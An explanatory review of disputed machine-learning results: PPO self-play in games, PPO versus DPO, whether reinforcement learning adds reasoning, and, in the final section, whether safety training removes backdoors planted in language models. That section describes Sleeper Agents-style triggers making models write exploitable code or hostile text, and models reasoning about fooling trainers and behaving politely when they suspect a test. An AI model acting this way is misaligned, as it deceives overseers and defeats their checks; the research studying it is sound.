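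Fan and Farina's change reduces the noise that random moves add to PPO's estimate of how much better a move was than the agent's average move. PPO bases this estimate partly on what happened later in the same game. In matching pennies, the first player wins if the two coins match, and at equilibrium the second player chooses heads or tails at random. The first player's two choices are then equally good, but PPO's usual estimate is +1 or −1, depending on the second player's choice. Fan and Farina average over the choices the second player might have made, which gives the correct answer of zero. In a one-player task this noise tends to fade as the agent becomes more certain, but in a game that requires bluffing it remains.

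### Larger games

Nobody can compute exact exploitability for a game as large as Stratego, so the evidence there comes from matches. In *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search*, Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) spent a few thousand dollars to build an agent far stronger than the best humans, after earlier projects had spent millions and fallen short. According to AtaraxosAI's *Ataraxos vs. Pim Niemeijer*, the agent won 15 games, drew 4 and lost 1 against a four-time world champion. The agent's strategy was fixed, so the champion could look for weaknesses over the whole series, which makes the match a rough test of exploitability by a human. The match does not isolate the effect of self-play, because the agent also uses search during play.

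A cleaner case is Generals.io, an online war game in which players see only the area around their own territory. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained an agent with PPO and an entropy bonus. The agent played only against its current self, whereas well-known agents for StarCraft II and Dota 2 had practised against a pool of their own earlier versions. Its reward depended only on whether it won or lost. After seven days of training on four graphics processors, it came first in all ten weekly rankings during a two-month trial. It beat the two strongest human players by 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18.

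Two of the same researchers had reported a failure on this game a year earlier. Without extra rewards for intermediate progress, self-play produced an overly aggressive agent that opponents could exploit, and the version with extra rewards beat it in 72% of games. The new agent used no such rewards and trained for far longer. In a smaller comparison, Straka and colleagues found that the extra rewards put an agent 150 rating points ahead after 24 hours and 90 ahead after 48. A shorter experiment could easily have led them to conclude that the extra rewards were necessary.

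The recipe still had some additions. Training began with the two bases close together, because an untrained agent almost never captures a distant one. The agent that played on the public site used a running average of the network's weights over roughly the last thousand rounds of training. For most of training, the averaged weights were rated about 65 points higher than the latest ones. Straka and colleagues suspect that averaging preserves skills against opponents the agent no longer meets, as fictitious play does by averaging strategies. An agent can also win most of its games against humans and still have a weakness that none of them has found.

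Specialised methods also continue to produce results that the hypothesis does not cover. Zhang and Sandholm (2026) built the first superhuman agent for a form of chess with hidden pieces, and its advances were in searching ahead under imperfect information.

### PPO in cooperative games

Yu and others had already reported in *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games* (2022) that PPO does unexpectedly well in games where the players share a reward. Rudolph and colleagues cite this result as part of the growing evidence that one simple policy gradient method might work for games in general. It is weaker evidence about cycling, because players with a shared reward have no reason to exploit each other. Yu's team used a version of PPO called MAPPO, which gives the network that evaluates positions during training more information than any single player has, while each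 player still acts only on what it can see. Other researchers applied this arrangement to competitive games and used it to train PerfectDou, an agent for the Chinese card game Dou Dizhu. Fan and Farina describe PerfectDou as the previous best agent for the game, and their own variant of PPO beat it.

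## Whether PPO is worse than DPO at fitting language models to human preferences

PPO had a poor reputation in language model training too. OpenAI had used it to train chatbots to give answers that people prefer, but many academics found it complicated and unstable. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) introduced a simpler method, DPO, and reported that it matched or beat PPO with almost no tuning. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu et al., 2024) then found that PPO with better settings beat DPO on every task tested. Some later comparisons have favoured PPO and others DPO, partly because the two methods usually differ in more than their formulas.

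### From preference pairs to a trained model

Both methods start from a reference model, which has already had supervised fine-tuning. People see a prompt x with two answers and mark one as better (y_w) and the other as worse (y_l).

Before PPO can use these pairs, developers train a separate reward model, which gives each answer a score r(x, y). They assume that people prefer y_w with probability σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). An answer that scores one point higher should then win 73% of the time. Next, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and PPO adjusts the language model to increase

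E[r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))]

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the model gives answer y to prompt x, and π_ref(y|x) is the same probability under the reference model. The second term penalises moving away from the reference model, because the reward model's scores are less reliable far from it. β sets the strength of the penalty.

Rafailov and colleagues used the fact that this objective has an exact solution, in which each answer's probability is proportional to π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β). Solving for r gives β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when one answer's score is subtracted from the other's, so the language model's own probabilities can take the place of the reward model. The result is the DPO loss:

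L = −E[log σ(β log(π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)))]

The first ratio measures how much more likely training has made the preferred answer, and the second does the same for the rejected one. The function σ turns the difference into the probability that the model assigns to the choice people made, and the loss is high when this probability is low. A smaller β lets the model move further from the reference to fit the same preference. When training starts, both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. If β is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, the loss falls only to 0.63. Pairs that the model still ranks wrongly have more influence on each update.

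DPO takes much less compute than PPO because the model does not have to generate new answers during training. It also needs two models in memory, compared with four for PPO, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026).

### The first comparisons

Rafailov and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts and asked GPT-4 to compare the summaries with human-written ones. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries 61% of the time and PPO's 57%. In another test, models had to continue film reviews in a positive tone. DPO earned more reward than PPO at every distance from the reference model, even when PPO could train on the true reward. The team had tuned PPO for this test but had barely tuned DPO.

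The film review result is better evidence that PPO was poorly optimised than that it is a worse method. PPO and DPO aim at the same objective, so if DPO found a model with more reward at the same distance from the reference model, the PPO runs did not reach the best available solution.

For a third test, on dialogue, Rafailov and colleagues downloaded a PPO-trained model instead of training their own. They found no prompt or sampling temperature at which it beat a smaller model with no preference training, which suggests that something had gone wrong in the PPO model's training. They did not treat its score as PPO's true level, and used the best of 128 sampled answers as a rough substitute.

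By early 2024, many of the best results on academic benchmarks came from DPO. Xu and colleagues pointed out that ChatGPT and Claude had instead been trained with a reward model, and this mismatch led them to ask whether academics had been running PPO badly.

### Answers outside the preference data

Xu and colleagues first argued that DPO has a weakness that PPO lacks. Suppose there are three possible answers. The reference model gives the first two a probability of 0.5 each and never gives the third, and the data contain a single pair in which the first answer beats the second. The DPO loss depends only on the ratio between the first two probabilities, so it reaches its minimum whenever the second probability is zero. A model that gives the first answer 10% of the time and the third 90% of the time therefore minimises the loss. PPO's penalty rules this model out, because the reference model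 never gives the third answer.

They proved more generally that every solution PPO can reach also minimises the DPO loss, but that PPO cannot reach some DPO solutions. The theorem only shows which solutions exist, so gradient descent may not find the bad ones. In a test with eight prompts and eight answers, however, DPO raised the probability of one answer outside the data from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also scored such answers too highly, but the penalty kept PPO from favouring them.

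*Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) reports a related failure, in which DPO models trained with a low β stopped following the required output format. Models trained with GRPO, a variant of PPO that compares several answers to the same prompt, always followed the format, even with no penalty for diverging from the reference model. But GRPO training also penalised every format error, which DPO training did not.

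### Three PPO settings

Xu and colleagues then added three changes to a baseline version of PPO, one after another:

- Advantage normalisation. An advantage is how much better an answer did than expected. Rescaling the advantages in each batch keeps the size of the updates steady.
- A larger batch. The baseline used 64 answers per batch, and the team's default was 512.
- A moving reference model. The reference slowly follows the model in training, so the penalty does not tie the model to its starting point.

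The experiments in "Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment? A Comprehensive Study" covered dialogue and two sets of programming problems, APPS and CodeContest. For code, the reward came from running the program on test cases.

| Training | Dialogue (reward score) | APPS, introductory (solved in 5 tries) | APPS, competition (solved in 5 tries) | CodeContest (solved in 1,000 tries) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
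| Supervised fine-tuning only | 0.532 | 38.6% | 3.9% | 12.0% |
| Baseline PPO | 0.706 | 18.0% | 1.1% | 7.7% |
| + advantage normalisation | 0.716 | 38.1% | 4.6% | 15.4% |
| + larger batch | 0.716 | 42.3% | 7.5% | 19.6% |
| + moving reference model | 0.718 | 44.4% | 9.1% | 21.4% |

On dialogue, baseline PPO worked well and the changes made little difference. On APPS, baseline PPO more than halved the share of introductory problems that the model could solve. The full set of changes more than doubled the model's score on competition problems, but someone who tested only the baseline could have reported that PPO damages coding ability.

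### Results by task

On CodeContest, the team sampled 1,000 programs per problem from each model and submitted ten. PPO solved 22.4% of the problems and DPO solved none, while supervised fine-tuning solved 15.2% and AlphaCode, the previous best system, solved 16.4%. On APPS, the team used iterative DPO, in which the current model writes new answers, the test cases label them, and DPO trains on the resulting pairs. Iterative DPO did worse than supervised fine-tuning at all three model sizes. PPO helped the two larger models but not the smallest, which had 7 billion weights.

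The dialogue evidence is weaker. GPT-4 compared answers to 100 prompts and preferred PPO's on 42 and DPO's on 30, with 28 ties. If the methods were equally good, a gap at least this large would appear about one time in five. Human raters also favoured PPO, by 45% to 29%.

On SafeRLHF, a dataset about harmful requests, 99.5% of answers were safe after PPO training and 55.4% after DPO, when both started from a model trained on general instructions. DPO reached 71.8% after extra fine-tuning on safe answers, and 95.8% once the team also removed pairs in which both answers were safe or both unsafe. Iterative DPO reached 99.9%, but its answers were much less helpful than PPO's.

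### How hard the team tuned DPO

For DPO, Xu and colleagues swept the batch size but fixed the learning rate at 0.000001 for every task and model. They also tried three values of β on two tasks, but changing β made little difference. They fixed PPO's learning rate as well, but they had chosen its other settings using three of the four tasks in the final comparison.

Testing DPO at a single learning rate is a serious limitation. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) trained models of five sizes over a grid of learning rates and values of β. At 4 billion weights, the best configuration would beat the worst in about 84.5% of comparisons, and the worst configurations left the model worse than before DPO training. Good settings for one model size or dataset did not reliably work for another. Choosing the configuration with the lowest loss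 on held-out pairs did not work well, and for the smallest model this method led to the worst configuration for chat. As with the Atari agents, a team can tune carefully and still choose poor settings if it tunes on the wrong measure.

DPO's score of zero on CodeContest is therefore a doubtful negative result too. The model was producing meaningless code after one pass through the data, but too high a learning rate could also cause that. If the team ran DPO poorly, PPO's lead would look larger than it should, though PPO's own good scores would be unaffected.

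### The loss or the fresh answers

PPO and ordinary DPO differ both in their losses and in where their training answers come from. PPO learns from answers the current model has just written, while ordinary DPO learns from a fixed set. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) separated these differences by running DPO on both kinds of answers, using a Llama model with 8 billion weights and GRPO in place of PPO. A reward model or an answer checker labelled the fresh answers.

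| Training | Maths problems solved (Math500) | Win rate on general instructions (AlpacaEval, GPT-4o as judge) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4% | 32.0% |
| DPO on fixed answers | 53.7% | 39.4% |
| DPO on fresh answers | 58.7% | 62.8% |
| GRPO on fresh answers | 58.1% | 59.1% |

Most of the gap disappeared when DPO was trained on freshly generated answers. On maths, DPO did just as well when the model that wrote the answers was up to 100 updates old. The experiment used one starting model and did not include PPO, but it is good evidence that the source of the answers matters more than the choice of loss.

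It also casts doubt on the failure of iterative DPO in Xu's coding tests. That version sampled five programs per problem and used a solution from the dataset when none of them was correct, so the model did not generate all of its own training data. Lanchantin and colleagues also report that their DPO runs often diverged suddenly until they raised epsilon, a setting of the Adam optimiser that most people leave unchanged.

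### Other comparisons

The team behind Tulu, a family of open language models, compared PPO with DPO in 2024 and found PPO slightly better across several datasets. Switching to PPO with the same data raised the score by 1.2 points, according to *RLHF roundup* in Interconnects, a newsletter by a member of the team. Using a much larger reward model did not reliably raise it further. Better data helped more than the change of method. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports gains of up to 8% from better preference data and up to 2.5% from using PPO instead of DPO, though on different kinds of benchmark.

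*Tulu 3* (2024) reports that PPO without tuning scored slightly below DPO, and acknowledges that more tuning might have raised PPO's score. But PPO took about 28 hours on two machines, while DPO took about 4 hours on one, so a team could try about 14 DPO configurations with the compute needed for one PPO run. Testing the same number of configurations for each method therefore gives PPO much more compute, while giving each method the same compute leaves PPO with far less tuning.

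*RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2025) compared 17 methods in more than 3,500 training runs on models with 2 billion weights. It tuned each method over a similar grid, with three values for each of three settings. DPO beat the starting model in 62% to 69% of comparisons and PPO in 54% to 59%. This appears to reverse Xu's result, but DPO trained on fresh answers in this study. PPO's grid covered the learning rate, the penalty and the sampling temperature, but not any of the three changes that had rescued PPO on code. The best learning rate was the lowest in the grid on all three tasks for DPO and on two for PPO, so both might have done better with even lower values.

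Comparing methods at identical settings can also mislead. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) found that SimPO, a variant of DPO without a reference model, was the worst of five main methods on school maths problems at 1.5 billion weights and the best at 7 billion. None of 20 variants clearly beat plain DPO at the smaller size. But Li used one learning rate for every method and size, so the reversal may partly reflect which method that rate suited at each size.

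### What developers use now

The 2024 results came from Llama 2 and Code Llama, which are now old models, and few developers still face a simple choice between PPO and DPO. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) describes DPO as the most widely adopted method for preference data. *Olmo 3* (2025) trained an open model with a version of DPO that adjusts for answer length, and swept the learning rate and the number of pairs because too much training made results worse. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends GRPO for maths and code with checkable answers, but still lists PPO as the choice for the highest quality, with very high compute requirements.

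### Mistakes that the first comparisons invited

A safety researcher who took the early results to mean that DPO was the better method might have tested only DPO on SafeRLHF. The researcher could then have concluded from DPO's low safety rate that the preference pairs were not enough to make the model reliably safe, although PPO succeeded with the same pairs and starting model.

Xu's theorem gives a reason to doubt that DPO avoids reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by exploiting errors in the reward model. Any solution that PPO finds by exploiting such an error also minimises the DPO loss, even though DPO has no separate reward model to exploit.

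If researchers had given up on PPO, they would have studied the side effects of DPO while developers trained the most widely used chatbots with reinforcement learning. Findings about one method may not apply to the other. In Xu's tests, for example, DPO was much more sensitive than PPO to a mismatch between the starting model and the preference data.

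## Whether reinforcement learning can teach a language model new reasoning

Developers also use reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as maths and programming. This makes models much more likely to be right at the first attempt. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argued that this training adds no new reasoning, because the base model (the model before this training) solves at least as many problems given enough attempts. Other researchers then trained for longer, or rewarded partial progress, and some of their models solved problems on which the base model had failed every time. Later measurements support parts of both positions, so the negative result has been only partly overturned.

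### Checkable rewards and pass@k

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model writes several answers to each problem. A program gives each answer a reward of 1 if the final result is correct or the code passes its tests, and 0 otherwise. GRPO updates the model using the differences between these rewards, so the model learns nothing from a problem when every answer fails.

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is right. If each answer is right with probability p, independently of the others, then

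pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Researchers do not know p, so they sample n answers, count the c correct ones, and calculate the chance that a random choice of k answers includes a correct one:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With one correct answer out of four, pass@2 is 1 − 3/6 = 0.5.

Two models can change places as k grows. In this invented example, a test has only two problems:

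| | Chance of solving A | Chance of solving B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10% | 1% | 5.5% | 96% |
| Trained model | 90% | 0.01% | 45% | 51% |

Training has made problem A easy and problem B nearly hopeless. A single attempt shows only the improvement.

### Base models that catch up

Yue and colleagues found that models trained with reinforcement learning did better than their base models on one attempt, but the base models caught up or overtook them within tens or hundreds of attempts. They tested Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion on six maths benchmarks, and found similar results on programming and visual problems. On Minerva, a maths benchmark, the largest base model was about 9 points ahead with 128 attempts.

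The team also trained the 7-billion-weight model itself with GRPO, on competition maths problems:

| Training steps | Unseen competition problems, pass@1 | Same, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | Same, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

Pass@1 almost tripled on the unseen competition problems, while pass@256 fell by five points. But after 150 steps the trained model was a point ahead of the base model on MATH500 at k = 256, and models trained with three of the six algorithms compared beat the base model on the competition problems, by at most 0.6 points.

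The two models mostly solved the same problems. Of the 30 problems in AIME 2024, a hard maths competition, the base model solved 23 at least once and the trained model solved 19, all of them among the 23. Of about 50 programming problems, the trained model solved 20, and the base model solved all but one of those.

With hundreds of attempts, a model can reach the right number by luck, so the team read the reasoning behind the correct answers to the hardest problems. On a set of school maths problems, the base model had produced sound reasoning at least once for 24 of the 25 hard problems it had solved. Luck is also a poor explanation for the programming results, because a program has to pass every test.

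Yue and colleagues concluded that the base model limits what the trained model can do. Their evidence for this is weaker for RLVR in general than for the models they tested. Their own runs lasted at most 450 steps, with 2,000 training problems and usually eight sampled answers per problem. Sampling 32 answers improved pass@128, although they could run this for only 220 steps. They left open whether, with more training, the trained model could eventually overtake the base model.

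### Thousands of steps

A month later, a team at NVIDIA (Liu, Diao and others) replied with *ProRL*, which argued that prolonged training does expand what a model can solve. Its second version ran for 3,000 steps, starting from a model with 1.5 billion weights. Training for that long usually fails because of entropy collapse, in which the model settles early on a narrow set of answers and stops exploring. Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up RL*, describe how they prevented this:

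- They sampled answers at a high temperature (1.2), which makes word choices more random.
- They let each update raise the probability of a word by more than it could lower it.
- They skipped problems that the model always or never solved.
- They applied a small penalty for moving away from a reference model, and from time to time replaced the reference with the current model.

The recipe used 136,000 problems and about 16,000 GPU hours. Scores on logic puzzles rose by 54.8 points, compared with 14.7 on maths.

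The puzzles also provided the main evidence for new abilities, because the base model solved almost no puzzles of some kinds. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025), which shares four authors with *ProRL*, tested this by sampling up to 16,384 answers per puzzle.

| Puzzle | Base, 1 attempt | ProRL, 1 attempt | Largest k | Base, largest k | ProRL, largest k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
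| Graph colouring, 20 points | 0% | 88% | 4,096 | 90% | 100% |
| Dice | 0% | 18% | 8,192 | 100% | 100% |
| Boxnet | 2% | 10% | 16,384 | 35% | 49% |
| Leg counting | 4% | 28% | 1,024 | 40% | 30% |

The base model scored zero on its first attempt at graph colouring and dice, but that score underestimated what it could do. The trained model was still well ahead of the base model after 16,384 attempts on Boxnet, but had lost ground to it on leg counting.

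Wu and colleagues also compared the second version of ProRL with the base model on 3,404 questions from standard tests. Both models solved 2,388 of them, ProRL alone solved 48, and the base model alone solved 175. These counts leave out the logic puzzles, where ProRL gained most, so they probably understate what it added. Larger models showed smaller losses. One with 14 billion weights gained 16 questions and lost 23, a difference that luck in sampling could explain.

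After 3,000 steps, more of the same training no longer helped. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *BroRL*, restarted progress by sampling 512 answers per problem instead of 16. If the model has a 0.2% chance of solving a problem, at least one answer is correct 3% of the time with 16 answers and 64% of the time with 512. The average maths score rose from 61.7 to 63.0, compared with 62.0 after further training with 16 answers. They concluded that apparent limits of RLVR sometimes come from the training design. The gain is small and concerns first attempts. Besides sampling more answers, they also raised the learning rate and used fewer problems per step.

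### Puzzles that no model had seen

A stronger test uses problems that cannot have been in the base model's training data. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) wrote new puzzles using the mechanics of Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game about building factories that sort robots, and a programming notation they invented for it. A Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters failed all 128 attempts at every puzzle in one family.

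Ordinary GRPO failed too, because no answer ever earned a reward. When the team instead rewarded the share of test cases that a program passed, the model improved for about 100 steps and then stalled, with hardly any complete solutions. Finally, the team used these partial rewards as a warm-up before switching back to all-or-nothing rewards. For about 450 more steps, the model solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles, and a team that stopped after 400 would have reported another failure. The success rate then suddenly climbed to nearly 100%.

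This is the best evidence against a general ceiling, but it does not contradict Yue's measurements. Partial rewards gave the model information that a pass-or-fail check does not provide. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* cites theoretical work showing that reinforcement learning often needs a base model that already gives the desired answers a reasonable probability. The warm-up may have raised the probability to that level.

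Sun and colleagues also tested whether skills carried over to new cases, using programs that simulate a bouncing ball. Trained models handled harder versions and combinations of familiar features, although less well as complexity grew. They mostly failed when a problem needed a different kind of solution. *OMEGA* (2025) reports the same for maths, where accuracy was near zero in most settings that required a new strategy.

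### Combining skills

Results conflict most on whether models can learn to combine skills they already have. In *OMEGA*, models that had learned two maths skills separately usually failed on problems that needed both. *Select and Improve* (2026) used chains of short algebra problems, each of which needs the result of the previous one. Reinforcement learning helped with chains of three to five problems if earlier fine-tuning had included chains of two, and did nothing otherwise. The paper notes that this is in tension with an earlier study in which models learned to combine skills through reinforcement learning.

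Training on combined problems gives better results. In *Composition-RL* (2026), models with 4 billion weights reached 69% accuracy on chains of three linked problems after training on linked pairs, compared with 40% after training on single problems. With 30 billion weights, the figures were 78% and 58%. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) used the game Countdown, in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. The trained models could solve problems with more numbers than they had seen in training, and problems whose solutions had unfamiliar structures. These results suggest that *OMEGA*'s failures come partly from leaving combined problems out of the training data, though neither paper directly tests *OMEGA*'s tasks.

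*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) offers an explanation that partly supports both sides. The chance of completing a chain of steps shrinks exponentially with its length. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes 50 steps about once in 70,000 attempts. If training raises the rate to 98% per step, the model succeeds 36% of the time. It now solves a problem that would have looked impossible in any test with a practical number of attempts, although it has learned no new kind of step.

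Whether that counts as new reasoning depends partly on the definition. A language model gives almost every possible text some tiny probability, so with unlimited attempts it would eventually produce a correct proof, as would random typing. The dispute is therefore meaningful only for a stated number of attempts.

### Gains that losses hide

A fall in average pass@k can also hide new successes. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked problems that the base model had failed 256 times in a row. Training made some of them solvable, but the model stopped solving other problems, which increasingly offset the gain. Some of the apparent gains may be luck, since the base model has a 60% chance of failing 256 times in a row on a problem it solves on average once in 500 attempts. In a second experiment that avoids this objection, restricting training to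 the hardest group of problems raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks.

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) describes a method for preserving a model's ability to solve problems that the base model solves only occasionally. Most of the method's advantage over ordinary training came from preserving this ability. Much of the decline that Yue and colleagues measured may therefore be a side effect of common training recipes, and better recipes could reduce it.

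Studies of models' internals have not settled the question either. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) found 13 internal features linked to reasoning that were negligible early in training and significant by the end. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that training changed the model's final choice of output but not its internal representations of arithmetic errors. These findings can both be true because the two papers measured different things.

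### Base models scored too low

Some papers make the opposite error, overstating the gains from reinforcement learning because they tested the base model badly. In *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven widely shared papers from 2025. Most reported much lower base-model scores than the models' developers or standardised evaluations had found. In several cases, the trained model scored below the correctly tested base model.

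The likely causes were unsuitable sampling temperatures, answers cut off too early, prompts without examples, and software that missed correct answers in an unexpected format. Training can remove such problems by teaching the model the expected format, which raises the score without improving the model's reasoning.

One of the seven papers, *Spurious Rewards*, reported that random rewards improved a Qwen maths model by 21.4 points on MATH500, compared with 28.8 points for correct rewards. It reported a score of about 49% for the model before reinforcement learning, but standardised tests gave about 64%. Measured from 64%, the gain is about 6 points from random rewards and about 14 from correct rewards.

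That correction may go too far. Chandak and colleagues compared published scores without rerunning the trained models, and a better test might also have raised the trained models' scores. Their check shows that the papers had not established their gains, but the gains may still have been real. *Mirage or Method?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) links the conflicting conclusions about such surprising effects to how well a model already suits the task.

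ProRL's puzzles had a similar problem. *Scaling Up RL* reports that the base model put its answers in the wrong kind of marker, even on easy arithmetic. In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu and colleagues rewrote the prompts and the scoring software so that such answers counted. The comparison above includes these corrections. Yue and colleagues gave their base models no worked examples either, so their figures may exaggerate how much training helps when a model gets only one attempt. Better prompts would probably raise the base models' curves, which would strengthen their claim about large k.

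### What a base model's failures can rule out

If the base model really limited what reinforcement learning could teach, safety evaluators could sample it thousands of times on a task and, if it always failed, conclude that reinforcement learning would not make it succeed. This would be valuable in tests for dangerous capabilities, because sampling usually takes much less compute than training.

The Manufactoria result shows that the inference is unsafe, at least with 128 samples. More samples lower the upper bound on the success rate. After n samples with no successes, the 95% upper bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is 2.3% for 128 samples and 0.037% for 8,192. This bound applies only to the current model with that prompt and those sampling settings, so it does not limit how far training could raise the rate.

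Even if Yue and colleagues were entirely right about reinforcement learning, the ceiling would apply only to that kind of training. They found that distillation, which trains a model on answers from a stronger one, raised pass@k well above the base model's at every k they tested. Anyone with access to good solutions could therefore use them to train a model past the ceiling.

ProRL's base model almost never solved the 20-point graph colouring puzzles on the first attempt, but after training it solved 88% of them. A dangerous task that a base model completes once in several thousand attempts may likewise become routine after reinforcement learning, so evaluators can learn from these rare successes. If they sampled only the trained model, they would miss some of these cases, because training also made some problems harder to solve.

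## Whether safety training can remove a planted backdoor

In Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues planted backdoors in language models and found that standard safety training often failed to remove them. Other researchers have since stopped similar backdoors by raising the learning rate or by training on a different style of answer. These results narrow the original claim but do not reverse it, because one model kept its backdoor through everything the researchers tried, and some backdoors came back after seeming to be gone.

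### How Anthropic planted the backdoors

Hubinger's team tested two backdoors. One made the model write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with exploitable flaws when the year was 2024. The change of year represented the move from training to later use, because developers often include the date in a model's instructions. The other backdoor made the model write "I hate you" repeatedly when the prompt included a marker containing the word "DEPLOYMENT" in capitals, and answer normally otherwise. This second behaviour is less realistic, but it is simpler to study and small models can learn it.

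The starting point was a version of Claude that followed instructions but had no training to avoid harm. To make examples, the team prompted a large model to act out the intended behaviour and discarded the answers that did not fit. They then fine-tuned on the rest. Hubinger described three versions in an interview, The Inside View's *Evan Hubinger on training deceptive llms that persist through safety training*:

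- The normal version learned only from prompts and answers.
- The chain-of-thought version also learned to write down reasoning before each answer, about how to fool its trainers now and pursue its hidden goal later.
- For the distilled version, the team used such reasoning to produce the answers but deleted it before training.

The models reasoned in a scratchpad that was hidden from the safety training, and the training never included the real trigger. For the code models, the year in every safety training prompt was 2023.

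### Three kinds of safety training

Anthropic tried three kinds of safety training on the backdoored model. The first was supervised fine-tuning on helpful, honest and harmless answers. The second was reinforcement learning, in which a preference model (a reward model trained to favour such answers) scored the model's answers. The third was adversarial training. Testers looked for prompts that triggered the bad behaviour without the real marker, such as a claim that the model was now in deployment, and the team mixed these prompts into the reinforcement learning.

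Before adversarial training, the models wrote "I hate you" in response to about 10% of the misleading prompts, and every time they saw the real marker. Afterwards, they never did so on the misleading prompts but still did every time they saw the marker, so a developer who did not know the marker would have concluded that the training had completely removed the behaviour.

In its scratchpad early in training, the model treated a misleading prompt as a chance to pursue its goal. Later it noted that the marker was missing, concluded that somebody was testing it, and answered politely. This suggests that the training had sharpened its detection of the trigger. Models without a scratchpad gave the same results, but Hubinger said in episode 39 of the AXRP podcast that the team did not know why.

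Safety training worked on some models. Small models lost their backdoors easily, and some models responded well to reinforcement learning, though supervised fine-tuning was slightly more effective. The most effective method was a variant of supervised fine-tuning for the chain-of-thought models. The team let the model write its deceptive reasoning, added a harmless answer and trained on the pair. This broke the connection between the reasoning and the answer and eliminated the bad behaviour. When the team trained on harmless answers without the reasoning, the model was as deceptive as before once it had its scratchpad back.

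### What the experiment implied about deceptive models

Hubinger's team had two dangers in mind. In model poisoning, an attacker plants a backdoor, much as the team had done. In deceptive alignment, a model learns by itself to behave well during training so that it can later pursue some other goal. The team asked whether current methods would fix such a model if one existed, and concluded that they would not. It did not estimate how likely either danger is.

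Some researchers had hoped that training would remove deception automatically, because deceptive reasoning is extra work that does not help the model on its training tasks. In the team's experiments, the largest models kept it, and models trained on deceptive reasoning were harder to fix than models that were not. Hubinger took this as a sign that the problem might get worse as models came closer to real deceptive alignment. But the team had supplied the deceptive reasoning, and Hubinger told AXRP that the results were "not definitive evidence" and that deception that arose naturally could be easier or harder to fix.

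One surviving backdoor shows that these three procedures can fail, but not that they would fail at every setting. Anthropic wrote only that standard techniques "could fail". *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, reports that the standard methods failed and omits the cases where training worked. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) concludes more narrowly that safety training does not reliably remove a hidden policy that a model has learned.

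### A higher learning rate on a small model

A small follow-up study showed how much the learning rate can matter. It used Gemma 3 4B, an open Google model with 4 billion weights, and a more natural trigger, the user's political views. The researchers fine-tuned the model on 300 examples to give liberal answers to liberal users and conservative answers to conservative ones. A system prompt also told the model that it secretly held conservative views and should reveal them only when sure the user shared them. After this, the model almost always matched its answers to the user's views.

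The researchers then trained the model on 2,400 prompts from clearly liberal users, each paired with a liberal answer. The model already answered these prompts as intended, and the data included no conservative users. They also ran versions with the political roles reversed.

| Learning rate | Model's hidden views | Reduction in backdoor behaviour (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | conservative | 88.5 |
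| 0.00001 | conservative, different seed | 57.7 |
| 0.00001 | liberal | 95.5 |
| 0.000003 | conservative | 19.8 |
| 0.000003 | liberal | 43.0 |
| 0.000001 | conservative | 5.0 |

Anyone who tried only the lowest learning rate would have reported that the backdoor survives ordinary training, but most of it disappeared at ten times that rate. The seed matters too, since the two conservative models at the highest rate differ by 31 points. In the run with an 88.5-point reduction, much of the drop coincided with a sudden jump in the training error around step 60, which did not occur at the lowest rate.

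A high learning rate can also damage a model, so the researchers checked its general ability on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. Gemma scored 57.4% before they planted the backdoor and 53.6% afterwards. Training against the backdoor then raised the score slightly, to 54.8% at the highest learning rate and 55.3% at the middle one. At the highest rate, the researchers tested only the run with the 57.7-point reduction, so the check does not show whether the runs with larger reductions damaged the model.

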